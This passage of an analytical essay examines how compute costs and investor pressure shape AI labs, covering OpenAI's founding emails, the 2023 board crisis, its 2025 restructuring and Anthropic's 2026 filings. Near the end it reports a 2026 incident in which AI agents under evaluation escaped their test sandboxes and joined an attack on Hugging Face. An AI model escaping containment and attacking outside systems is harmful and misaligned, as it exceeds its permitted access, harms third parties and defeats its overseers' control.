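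A month later Sutskever gave figures for this in an email headed "The business of building AGI". OpenAI had 600 graphics chips and needed 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000, 167 times as many as OpenAI. He thought spending would have to grow exponentially, but that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build AGI.

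In the same email he wrote that OpenAI had to have the best AI results every year and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". No investor had asked for this. The founders wanted to lead in research because they thought whoever built AGI first would set the terms for everyone else. OpenAI's ambition to lead therefore came before the investor pressure that is supposed to explain it.

The prospect of money also affected the founders before anyone had invested. On 20 September 2017, after weeks of negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman admitted to him and Altman that the thought of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. They wrote that they had not pressed the question of who would control the company, because "we thought that our equity is good enough". This is unusually direct evidence, since they wrote it at the time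 and were embarrassed by what they were admitting.

By January 2018 the founders had considered and dropped an initial coin offering, in which OpenAI would have sold digital tokens to the public. Musk told them they were on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that the people he had spoken to had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. This supports step 2 more strongly than a theoretical argument would, because the same people would give much more if they could own part of the result. Brockman still wanted to try to remain a nonprofit, and said OpenAI was not willing "to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

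On 17 December 2018 Altman told Musk, who had already left the board, that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth". Musk replied on 26 December that without a dramatic change OpenAI had zero chance of being relevant next to Google and its subsidiary DeepMind. He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

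Altman said that OpenAI could pay its bills, and Musk said that it could not catch Google, so both could have been right. The argument that the cost of compute pushes a lab toward commercial dominance applies only to a lab that cares about catching Google. OpenAI did care, and within three months it had announced its for-profit arm.

Taken literally, though, Musk's prediction was wrong. OpenAI raised a little over $1 billion in 2019, nearly all of it from Microsoft, and released GPT-3 the following year. It eventually needed billions a year, but it became relevant well before it had them. Musk had also been planning a competing AI effort at Tesla, so he was not a neutral judge of OpenAI's chances.

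### What a funding threat can achieve

Even a lab that doesn't want to dominate may have to do what its investor wants. In one of three cases that Weiss works out, a startup has public-spirited controllers, but its only investor threatens to cut off funding unless they drop a safety feature. The feature would make the product somewhat less profitable but add 10 to its value to society. The cases differ in *V*, the product's value without the feature.

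| Value without the feature | Value with it | Choice without the threat | Choice under the threat | Cost of the threat to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Don't release (0) | Don't release (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature (5) | Close down (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature (15) | Release without it (5) | 10 |

In general the threat costs society

max(0, *V* + 10) − max(0, *V*).

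If the product is harmful even with the feature, the controllers would never have released it, so the threat changes nothing. If the product is worthwhile only with the feature, the controllers let the startup close, and society loses a beneficial product. If the product is worthwhile either way, the controllers give in to the threat.

A lab's controllers give in to financial pressure because they are sincere. Refusing would spare them personal complicity but leave everybody worse off. Only controllers who would reject any avoidable risk, whatever the consequences, could refuse, and Weiss thinks such "fundamentalists" would also do harm. So when a lab drops a safeguard under financial pressure, outsiders can't conclude that its leaders never meant what they said.

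But the model gives the investor a very strong hand. To begin with, there is no one else to ask for money. Suppose the controllers think there is a probability *p* of finding another funder who would pay for the product with its safety feature. Refusing is then worth *p*(*V* + 10) on average, and giving in is worth *V*, so they should refuse whenever

*p* > *V* / (*V* + 10).

The controllers need a one-in-three chance of finding other money when *V* is 5, and a 90 per cent chance when *V* is 90. Controllers who believe their product will do enormous good, such as lab founders who expect AI to cure diseases, are therefore the easiest to pressure, because they have the most to lose if the company closes.

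The investor may also be bluffing about walking away. Suppose the product would earn the investor $90 million with the feature and $100 million without it, and needs another $20 million to finish. If the controllers insist on the feature, the investor can pay the $20 million and collect $90 million, or walk away with nothing. Walking away would cost the investor $70 million to punish the startup for a $10 million disagreement. A fund that deals with many startups might do it anyway to protect its reputation for carrying out threats, or because it has a better use for the $20 million. Otherwise the controllers can call the bluff and keep the feature.

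Competitors make things worse. In the model, society gets 0 if the startup closes, but in reality a less careful company might release a product in its place. If that product were worth −8 to society, the controllers in Weiss's middle case would prefer releasing their own product without the feature, at −5, to closing down. They would knowingly release something harmful because they expected a competitor to release something worse. Every lab can reason this way about the others, and the model produces this result even when the founders aren't greedy.

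### Can anyone still starve Anthropic of money?

Judging by Anthropic's 2026 filings, no single investor could now make this threat work. From the October filing, Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand, with cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts cash and short-term investments at $122 billion and the half-year's free cash flow at about $3.45 billion, after $482 million of capital spending. By either count, Anthropic had used little of the money its investors gave it. It then raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

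Anthropic's commitments are much larger than its savings. Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion in October. A week after the first filing, an amendment listed $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, stretching to 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Tully looked at seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70 per cent of them by value, so it owes $441 billion whether or not it uses the machines.

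Anthropic has committed to spending billions on compute, but its customers have not made matching commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80 per cent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. It told prospective shareholders, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

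Anthropic has to grow, but whether it has to dominate depends on how much revenue its compute contracts require. About $70.7 billion in contracted compute payments falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate ($17.0 billion × 4 = $67.8 billion). Payments through the end of 2030 total $451.6 billion, or about $106 billion a year. To cover them from sales alone, Anthropic would need average revenue about 57 per cent above the third-quarter rate, plus enough for salaries and other expenses. Its revenue had just grown by 47 per cent in a single quarter.

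The share of the market this requires depends on how big the market is. The sizes below are hypothetical.

| Yearly spending on AI models, all labs | Share Anthropic would need to earn $106 billion |
|---|---|
| $150 billion | 71% |
| $300 billion | 35% |
| $600 billion | 18% |
| $1,000 billion | 11% |

Anthropic's compute commitments are a bet that its market will be large. In a trillion-dollar market, it could come third or fourth and still pay for its compute. It would need to dominate only if the market turned out to be small.

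Anthropic chose to make this bet, but the way suppliers price compute encouraged it. In the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts. Rijo reports that these purchases and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations were the main reasons Anthropic went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million operating loss in the third. Staying free to slow down costs a lab more because it must promise years of growth to get lower compute prices. This is a better argument than the six-step version because it explains how the cost of compute could constrain a lab even if no investor made a demand.

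Some contracts are more flexible. Willison (2026) quotes a filing in which SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns Musk's AI lab xAI, discloses that Anthropic will pay it $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Anthropic can therefore get out cheaply, but SpaceX, which owns one of its competitors, can also cut off its compute on the same notice.

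### Lenders and suppliers as alternative funders

In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Of this debt, $34.5 billion was for chips and about $15.2 billion was for five data centres. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money for the chips, buys them and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders.

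Broadcom, which supplies the equipment, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The lenders of the remaining $4.5 billion had no such protection and are repaid after the others. They charge 8.5 per cent interest, while the largest group of protected lenders charges 5.75 per cent. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to limit the growth of compute in the near term.

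Debt like this undermines step 4 of the argument for dominance. A lender charging 8.5 per cent earns the same return whether Anthropic leads the market or comes fourth, as long as Anthropic pays. In effect the lender has accepted a far stricter profit cap than OpenAI asked of Khosla, and has no reason to push for a thousandfold success. But a lender can't be told to think of the money as a donation. OpenAI's early investors had no right to a payment in any given year, whereas Anthropic's lenders expect one on time. Borrowing therefore reduces the pressure to win but increases the pressure to keep selling steadily, which could be just as awkward for a lab that wanted to withdraw a profitable but dangerous model.

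The guarantors also have a financial interest, because Broadcom and Google, which supports the data-centre debt, make money when Anthropic uses more chips. Amazon's terms are closer to classic staged financing. According to the investment firm InterCapital, $20 billion of Amazon's $25 billion equity investment depends on milestones, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business. Weiss's single-investor model fits Anthropic badly because Anthropic can choose among many funders. But several of the biggest would object if it slowed down, so it gains little from being able to switch between them.

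### The pressure from rivals

The filing gives some support to the missing premise that only the leader survives. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models help build better models, and as telling investors that the company will lose to its competitors if this plan fails. Anthropic described the same self-reinforcing lead in its 2023 pitch deck, and such a lead could leave the runner-up with nothing worth buying. But the warning isn't a forecast, because companies fill the risk section of a prospectus with everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

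Leads have not lasted so far. OpenAI was well ahead when it released ChatGPT, and in 2023 most venture firms thought Anthropic was an also-ran. By June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of both OpenAI and xAI, mainly because it had focused early on business customers. Axios added that this lead could be fleeting too, since Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI infrastructure. When the order keeps changing, a lab can fall behind and recover, but every lab also has a reason to keep spending because no position is safe.

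Much of the pressure therefore comes from what other labs are doing, and it could ease without chips becoming cheaper. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company divides its compute, among other things. Anthropic says there that it would expect its numbers to change if the labs coordinated to slow down, but it is not prepared to slow down first. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own, but will adopt the rest of its proposals for slowing down only if the whole industry does.

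### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states. He conceded that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. In 2024, when FTX's bankruptcy estate was selling its shares in Anthropic, the company had ruled out Saudi buyers.

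His reasoning closely follows the first few steps of the argument. He thought more than $100 billion was available in the Middle East, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without some of it. He would have preferred that no American lab take the money, but others were already taking it, which left Anthropic at a disadvantage.

Amodei wanted purely financial investments with no control attached, and he remained opposed to building large training centres in the region. But he also recognised that investors who might join future rounds would have some soft power, and that it could become harder to refuse them other things later. He planned to find out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to anything else, and to hold firm if investors asked for more. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's next round that September.

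Amodei's explanation to his staff is some of the best evidence that the cost of compute can change what a mission-driven lab is willing to do. The decision was unpopular, and he had good reason to present it as necessary only if he believed it was. The explanation shows a founder giving up a scruple about whose money to take, but not a safety measure, and his stated aim was to stay at the frontier, which is less than dominating the market. An early investor who had heard Anthropic's 2021 plan to concentrate on research would still have been surprised to read it.

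### Better algorithms and the company's own revenue

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, has cast doubt on step 1. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that recent growth in what models can do has come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of using the same chips. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually overestimated the number of operations. In 2023 Anthropic had planned to use about 10²⁵ operations for its next big model, so the figure for most of its models had grown less than tenfold in three years.

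Suppose a model's capability depends on compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that this efficiency improves fivefold a year. A lab with a tenth of its competitor's compute can then match the competitor's present model after log 10 / log 5 years, or about 17 months. A model that far behind may be good enough for some safety research but useless for other work, such as studying dangers that only the newest models present. The delay is a serious disadvantage in selling to customers who want the best model available.

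But finding better algorithms also takes compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Sutskever made a similar point in July 2017 when he compared AI to particle physics, where physicists have to supply the ideas but need a big enough accelerator to find out which ones are right. Anthropic's spending is consistent with this. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on running models for customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. The second figure is hard to reconcile with Tully's figure of $5.6 billion for all compute in the second quarter, so it may include some other costs. Even so, Anthropic evidently spent far more on research than on running models for customers.

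Kaplan's claim therefore weakens the idea that a lab must pay for ever-larger training runs, though research remains expensive. It also implies that the lab has more discretion. A lab that needs compute for thousands of experiments can run fewer of them and progress more slowly, whereas one that needs it for a single gigantic training run has to find all of it or give up.

Revenue can also make a lab more independent. In Weiss's model, a startup that can pay for its own safety feature doesn't need another funder, so the investor's threat is empty. According to Tully, Anthropic was earning $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute by the second quarter of 2026, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025. On this view, commercial success protects the mission, and an early backer could in good conscience have hoped for both.

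How much commercial success protects a lab depends on what the lab does with the money. A company that earned more than it spent and kept its commitments small could afford to hold back a model for a year. Anthropic has used its success to sign contracts it can meet only by becoming more successful still, so it now largely depends on customers instead of investors. Those customers can't vote on its board, and no single customer could easily dictate terms. But they would leave if its models fell behind, so together they are harder to resist than an investor who might be bluffing.

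### Labs that took other routes

Safe Superintelligence is the closest to a counterexample to step 4. Sutskever co-founded it in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, promising that its only product would be a safe superintelligence and that the work would be protected from short-term commercial pressure. With no revenue and nothing to sell, the company raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a reported valuation of $32 billion. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever argued that the larger labs' advantage in compute was smaller than it looked because they used so much of their compute to serve customers.

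Its investors clearly did not need evidence of sales. They were backing a famous scientist, and few other founders could get the same terms. They did not demand growth, but people who invest at a $32 billion valuation in a lab with no product presumably expect an enormous payoff. The $3 billion is also small compared with the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes for a single year.

Inflection fits the argument better. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, and made it a public benefit corporation. It offered a friendly chatbot called Pi, and in June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. That was plenty of capital for a company of its size, but Inflection had no business that would justify the next, much larger round. Its status as a public benefit corporation did not keep the team together. Nine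 months after the 2023 round, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff in a deal reportedly worth about $650 million. What remained of Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses.

Musk followed his own advice at xAI, which he started in March 2023. Weiss notes that he formed it as a benefit corporation in Nevada, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped that status by May 2024. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026. Musk's lab now has the billions he told OpenAI it needed, and some of the largest computing centres in the world. In May 2026 xAI was training its Grok 5 model at one of them, Colossus II. At the time, SpaceX was renting out capacity there and at the original Colossus to Anthropic, which Axios ranked ahead of xAI.

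## Did OpenAI's limits hold once investors had much to lose?

When the first investors accepted OpenAI's terms in 2019, it had no product, and their stakes might have ended up worthless. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe a conflict in such terms, since a lab takes money from people who want a profit and then lets self-appointed guardians decide how much of that profit to sacrifice. By November 2023, outside buyers were preparing to buy shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the guardians made a decision that could have wiped out most of that value.

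### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid". Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to remove him, had joined the board in 2018 believing that OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she testified that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them, which made it hard to supervise him. By the following Tuesday the board had agreed to take him back.

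The venture funds had much to lose but very little power. *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) listed Khosla Ventures, Thrive Capital and Sequoia Capital among the firms whose investments were in doubt. Most of the listed firms had bought in that April through a $300 million tender offer, in which outsiders buy shares from existing holders. The purchase gave them a claim on profits but no control. Some funds explored suing the board, but on Monday afternoon the directors still showed no sign of backing down.

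Microsoft had invested $13 billion and had no board seat either, but it could offer OpenAI's staff jobs. The day after the firing, Microsoft president Brad Smith reported that the company had created a subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. and had the papers ready to file, according to court documents quoted in Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files*. Just before midnight on Sunday, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab at Microsoft. Nadella testified that he had wanted to hire both men and to keep them from starting a competitor or joining Google or xAI, Courthouse News reported.

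By Monday evening nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Microsoft's job offer made the threat much stronger, because the staff could move together to one employer instead of scattering among many. If they had not threatened to leave, Microsoft would have gained two executives and OpenAI would have kept its researchers. Together, the letter and the offer left the directors to choose between reinstating Altman and running a nonprofit whose staff had moved to its largest investor.

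The threat to sue probably put little extra pressure on the board. The venture funds also needed Microsoft's hiring plan to fail, because if the staff had moved, the funds would have owned part of a company without its employees. One investor, Microsoft, made the staff's threat to leave credible by offering to hire them, but investors as a group did not defeat the board.

People disagree about why the staff signed, but money was clearly one motive, and some also signed to save the lab or its safety work. In a 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers denied that employees had acted solely for money. In Obsolete's *OpenAI Admitted its Nonprofit Board is About to Have a Lot Less*, a former employee who signed said "People had millions of dollars on the line, myself included", because a second tender offer, at the $86 billion valuation, was under way. The same person said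 many colleagues did not trust Altman but thought the company would die without him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety, according to a trial report on SarkariForms.

The board formally controlled even whether employees could sell their units. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which covers a vehicle holding those units, lets the manager decide how many units employees may sell in a tender offer, at what price and to whom. The manager was a company that the nonprofit owned. But a threat to block the sale would have been useless against employees who were already prepared to leave.

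Fortune (2023) concluded, "Looks like the money won." Microsoft had already told an interviewer that it wanted changes to OpenAI's governance, and it gained a non-voting observer on the nonprofit's board. Microsoft, the largest investor, also helped choose directors who were supposed to be independent of investors. GeekWire reported from the 2026 trial that Nadella had objected to two possible directors, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he suggested, later joined the board. Nadella said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them.

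### Could the investors have sued?

A shareholder in an ordinary company can accuse its directors of breaching a duty to the company and its shareholders. The directors who fired Altman owed no such duty to OpenAI's investors, because they ran the nonprofit and their duties were to it and its charitable purpose. As Minor Myers, a law professor, said in Tong, Hu and Godoy's *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing*, "There is nobody exactly who is in the seat of an injured investor".

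The investors held their stake in the for-profit company under the nonprofit, so they might have tried to sue that company's manager instead. But the company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit, as an LLC's agreement is allowed to do. Investors who claimed that the board had destroyed the company's value would have had to explain why that mattered under a contract that did not require the company to make money.

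Delaware does not allow an LLC agreement to remove the implied duty of good faith. But that duty mainly fills gaps in a contract, and this contract dealt directly with the conflict between profit and mission. Investors could have argued that firing Altman did nothing for the mission, but protecting a charity's purpose is normally the job of a state attorney general. Paul Weitzel, another law professor quoted by Tong and colleagues, thought investors would have a "weak case" even if they found a way to sue, because the law gives companies wide freedom to make decisions that backfire.

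The full operating agreement is not public, so an unpublished clause might have helped investors. The Aestas agreement suggests that some holders could expect little. Anyone who acquired an interest but whom OpenAI had not agreed to admit as a member could not vote, take part in management or inspect the books. Once a year, they could pay an accounting firm to check that they had received the payments they were owed.

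The legal limits on investors held in November 2023, but the board failed because it had no comparable protection against losing the staff. Aprill and colleagues concluded that Altman had gathered so much power in the company and Silicon Valley that he, not the board, was in charge.

### Money that depended on removing the limits

In October 2024 the next large investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion. They reportedly attached a deadline to their investment rather than relying on a lawsuit. heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co* says that within two years the nonprofit's board had to give up control and OpenAI had to remove the limits on profits. If both happened, the investors' notes would turn into shares worth a little over 4 per cent of the company.

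Reports differ on what would happen if it did not, but they are largely compatible. Computing's *OpenAI's record funding round comes with strings attached* says that investors could withdraw their money, and ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* says that some could either withdraw it or renegotiate. According to The Peak, documents seen by The New York Times showed that the investment would become debt. A note that never becomes a share is still a debt, and a lender can demand repayment or ask for better terms.

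SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, agreed on 31 March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, including money from co-investors, at a valuation of $260 billion before the new money. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out two payments. The first, of $10 billion, was due in April. The second, in December, would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall", and $10 billion otherwise. The waterfall was the set of rules for who got paid, in what order and up to what limit, so it included the profit caps. OpenAI stood to lose between $10 billion and $20 billion if it missed the deadline, depending on whether the co-investors still took part.

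SoftBank would have withheld money it had not yet paid, as in staged financing, whereas the 2024 investors could reportedly ask for money back. This refund right gives investors an unusual kind of leverage. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for a stake that will be worth $150 million if the cap is removed and $80 million if it stays. Without a refund right, an investor who dislikes the cap can complain, but the best option is still to keep the $80 million stake. With one, the investor can leave with $100 million, so the threat to leave is believable. If the capped stake were worth $120 million, the threat would not be believable, because the investor would lose $20 million by leaving. A refund right therefore gives investors the most leverage when they have paid a price based on the cap being removed.

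An investor in Weiss's funding-threat model might have to abandon a valuable stake to carry out the threat. A right to repayment solves that problem, and it also raises the cost to the lab of refusing. In 2022 OpenAI could have kept its caps without giving any money back. After October 2024, keeping them could mean repaying $6.6 billion, and OpenAI was spending fast. If it had only $1 billion of the round left at the deadline, it would need $5.6 billion from somebody else, who could also demand that the caps go. The directors would then be weighing the value of a limit that might matter many years later against a repayment due immediately.

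OpenAI told California's attorney general that "many potential investors" had declined to join its recent rounds because of its governance. Obsolete contrasts this with an earlier report that the October round was oversubscribed. Both could be true, since some funds may have refused while others asked for more shares than were available. But if the round was oversubscribed, OpenAI may have been able to reject investors' conditions, at least in 2024.

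### From nonprofit control to a public benefit corporation

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a Delaware public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Critics, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI was based, and Delaware, where it was incorporated, to stop the plan because attorneys general oversee charities. The critics argued in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that OpenAI's purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build it, and that the nonprofit would put that purpose at risk by giving up control over how AGI is developed.

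On 5 May 2025 OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, but it still intended to remove the caps. SoftBank's finance chief said that for SoftBank "nothing has really changed". This makes sense because SoftBank's published condition concerned the waterfall and did not mention the nonprofit.

Not For Private Gain (2025) objected that a nonprofit's power to elect a corporation's directors does not let it change their legal duties. The nonprofit could dismiss a director who chose profit over the mission, but the replacement would have the same duty to balance the two and might make the same choice. The group asked for a charter that put the mission first in every decision.

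The attorneys general got OpenAI to agree that its directors would consider the mission alone, not shareholders' financial interests, but only on safety and security issues. The agreement is in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed the day before OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October.

| | Before October 2025 | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
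| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped shares |
| Ordinary business decisions | Mission comes before profit | Directors balance the mission against shareholders' and others' interests |
| Safety and security decisions | Mission comes before profit | Directors consider only the mission |
| Nonprofit's control | Runs the company through a manager it owns | Appoints the directors and can remove them |
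| Nonprofit's share of the money | Everything above the caps | A shareholding, then worth about $130 billion |

A committee of the nonprofit's board must approve the company's actions on safety and security, and can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board. The nonprofit must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission.

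Investors gained ordinary shares, which are far easier to value and eventually sell on a stock exchange than a capped claim. Nolan (2025) also expected investors to have a potentially more prominent voice in governance. They still cannot appoint directors, because the memorandum gives the nonprofit the "sole" power to do so. It doesn't describe the power to remove directors as "sole", which leaves open whether shareholders might share that power.

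Microsoft, whose consent OpenAI needed, did well out of the deal. It gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, but Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Hood had expected in 2019 that Azure would bring in the real money. The deal also replaced Microsoft's capped stake with uncapped shares.

### OpenAI's case, and what the nonprofit gave up

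OpenAI (2025) told the attorney general that the restructuring continued nearly a decade of changes made to serve its mission, and that a large shareholding would give the nonprofit more resources. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, argued that the more the company succeeds, "the more the non-profit's equity stake will be worth", according to ITPro's *Microsoft gives OpenAI restructuring plans the green light*. The nonprofit would start with a $25 billion commitment, partly for health research.

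OpenAI also defended dropping the caps in particular, saying that they made sense when one company might dominate AGI but not in a world with many strong competitors. If that is right, extreme profits are unlikely and the caps would seldom have applied. Keeping them would then have cost investors little, so it is hard to see why SoftBank made so much money depend on their removal. SoftBank may only have wanted ordinary shares that it could sell, but OpenAI could have met that wish with simpler shares that still had a ceiling on payouts.

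A rough comparison shows what the nonprofit traded. In May 2026 its stake was worth about $200 billion of the company's $852 billion, or about 23.5 per cent. Under the old rules, OpenAI's investors could take more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received anything. If that figure were exactly $250 billion and the nonprofit kept its present share, the nonprofit would receive the following amounts.

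| Total paid out over time | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part as a shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $47 billion |
| $327 billion | $77 billion | $77 billion |
| $852 billion | $602 billion | $200 billion |
| $3,000 billion | $2,750 billion | $705 billion |

The nonprofit does better with the shareholding if OpenAI is moderately successful, and better with the caps if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, which is the outcome the caps were designed for. The shareholding also lets the nonprofit sell shares to pay for grants now. The comparison depends on investors' combined limit of $250 billion. If that limit had been $1 trillion, the shareholding would be better up to total payouts of about $1.3 trillion.

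The caps are hard to pin down because OpenAI has not published its operating agreement or a full list of them. Evidence from the trial suggests that they were loosening well before 2025. GeekWire describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that projected a return of $92 billion on $13 billion invested, with a footnote showing an increase of 20 per cent a year from 2025. A fixed annual increase looks more like a contract term than a forecast, so $92 billion was probably the ceiling on Microsoft's payout. If so, the ceiling would have reached about $191 billion after four increases, and Microsoft would have hit it only if its stake grew faster than 20 per cent a year for a long time.

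The public also doesn't know how OpenAI valued the nonprofit's right to everything above the caps. California agreed not to object based on OpenAI's statement that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit, and the memorandum contains no figures for that right. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert, testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in both the 2023 Microsoft deal and the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return. Musk's lawyers were paying him and had asked him to assume certain facts, which he worked from. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether there was any part of the mission the nonprofit could not afford to pursue, Schizer replied that it could have had more money with a more careful board.

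The value of the nonprofit's stake also doesn't show how much money the nonprofit was using. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees there before March 2026. That month, the nonprofit announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, or about 0.5 per cent of the value of its stake.

### Delays and a pause in 2026

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that one of OpenAI's remaining limits works, but Kolter did not say what the delays cost or whether OpenAI's managers would have chosen them anyway.

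Not For Private Gain (2026) reconstructs a harder test from that summer, using OpenAI's disclosures and news reports. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their isolated test environments, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. It took the company another week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

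On 18 August OpenAI announced new safeguards and said it was slowing its training. It had paused some work on Astra, a forthcoming model whose hacking abilities it thought might be critical, the highest risk level in its safety framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and said it planned to release Astra "soon".

The pause delayed some of OpenAI's most valuable work and was consistent with the company's duty to consider only the mission when making safety decisions. But a board that cared only about profit would probably have paused too. OpenAI's models had broken into another company, which reported the attack to the police, and another attack could have brought lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers. The delay was small compared with those risks, since OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after announcing the slowdown.

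The evidence that the limits worked would be stronger if the nonprofit's committee had ordered a pause that managers or shareholders opposed. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack, but it is not publicly known whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes or ordered the pause. The decisions in June and July are also hard to reconcile with a rule that safety comes first. But the people who made them may not have understood what they were seeing, and a board's legal duty can do little to prevent such mistakes.

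The committee may also be too thinly staffed to catch such mistakes. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. Apart from Kolter, every member of the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's board in September 2026. The memorandum gave OpenAI until late October to have a second director who served only the nonprofit, and OpenAI had not yet named one. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". If the directors share his view, they are unlikely to use the committee's powers against the company's wishes.

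### What the later investors expected

No public document shows a 2019 investor asking OpenAI to promise to remove the caps. The funds that bought shares in April 2023 also accepted the limits, with no known right to leave. When the board fired Altman seven months later, some investors could only ask lawyers whether they had a case. Investors in 2024 and 2025, by contrast, made their money conditional on OpenAI removing the caps. They agreed to this before anyone knew the outcome, so it is good evidence of what they expected.

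Investors were not certain that OpenAI would remove the caps on their returns. SoftBank apparently thought removal likely enough to commit $20 billion regardless, but it made the rest of its investment conditional on removal, which it would not have needed to do if it had been sure. It would hardly have accepted a valuation of $260 billion if it had been sure the caps would stay.

Investors seem to have cared less about control. Those who invested in 2024 reportedly wanted the nonprofit to lose control. It kept the power to appoint every director, yet none of them is publicly known to have asked for a refund. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion in December 2025, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Two months later it agreed to invest another $30 billion, which would raise its stake to about 13 per cent. By then SoftBank knew that the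 nonprofit's committee could halt a release and that the directors had to ignore shareholders' interests when making safety decisions.

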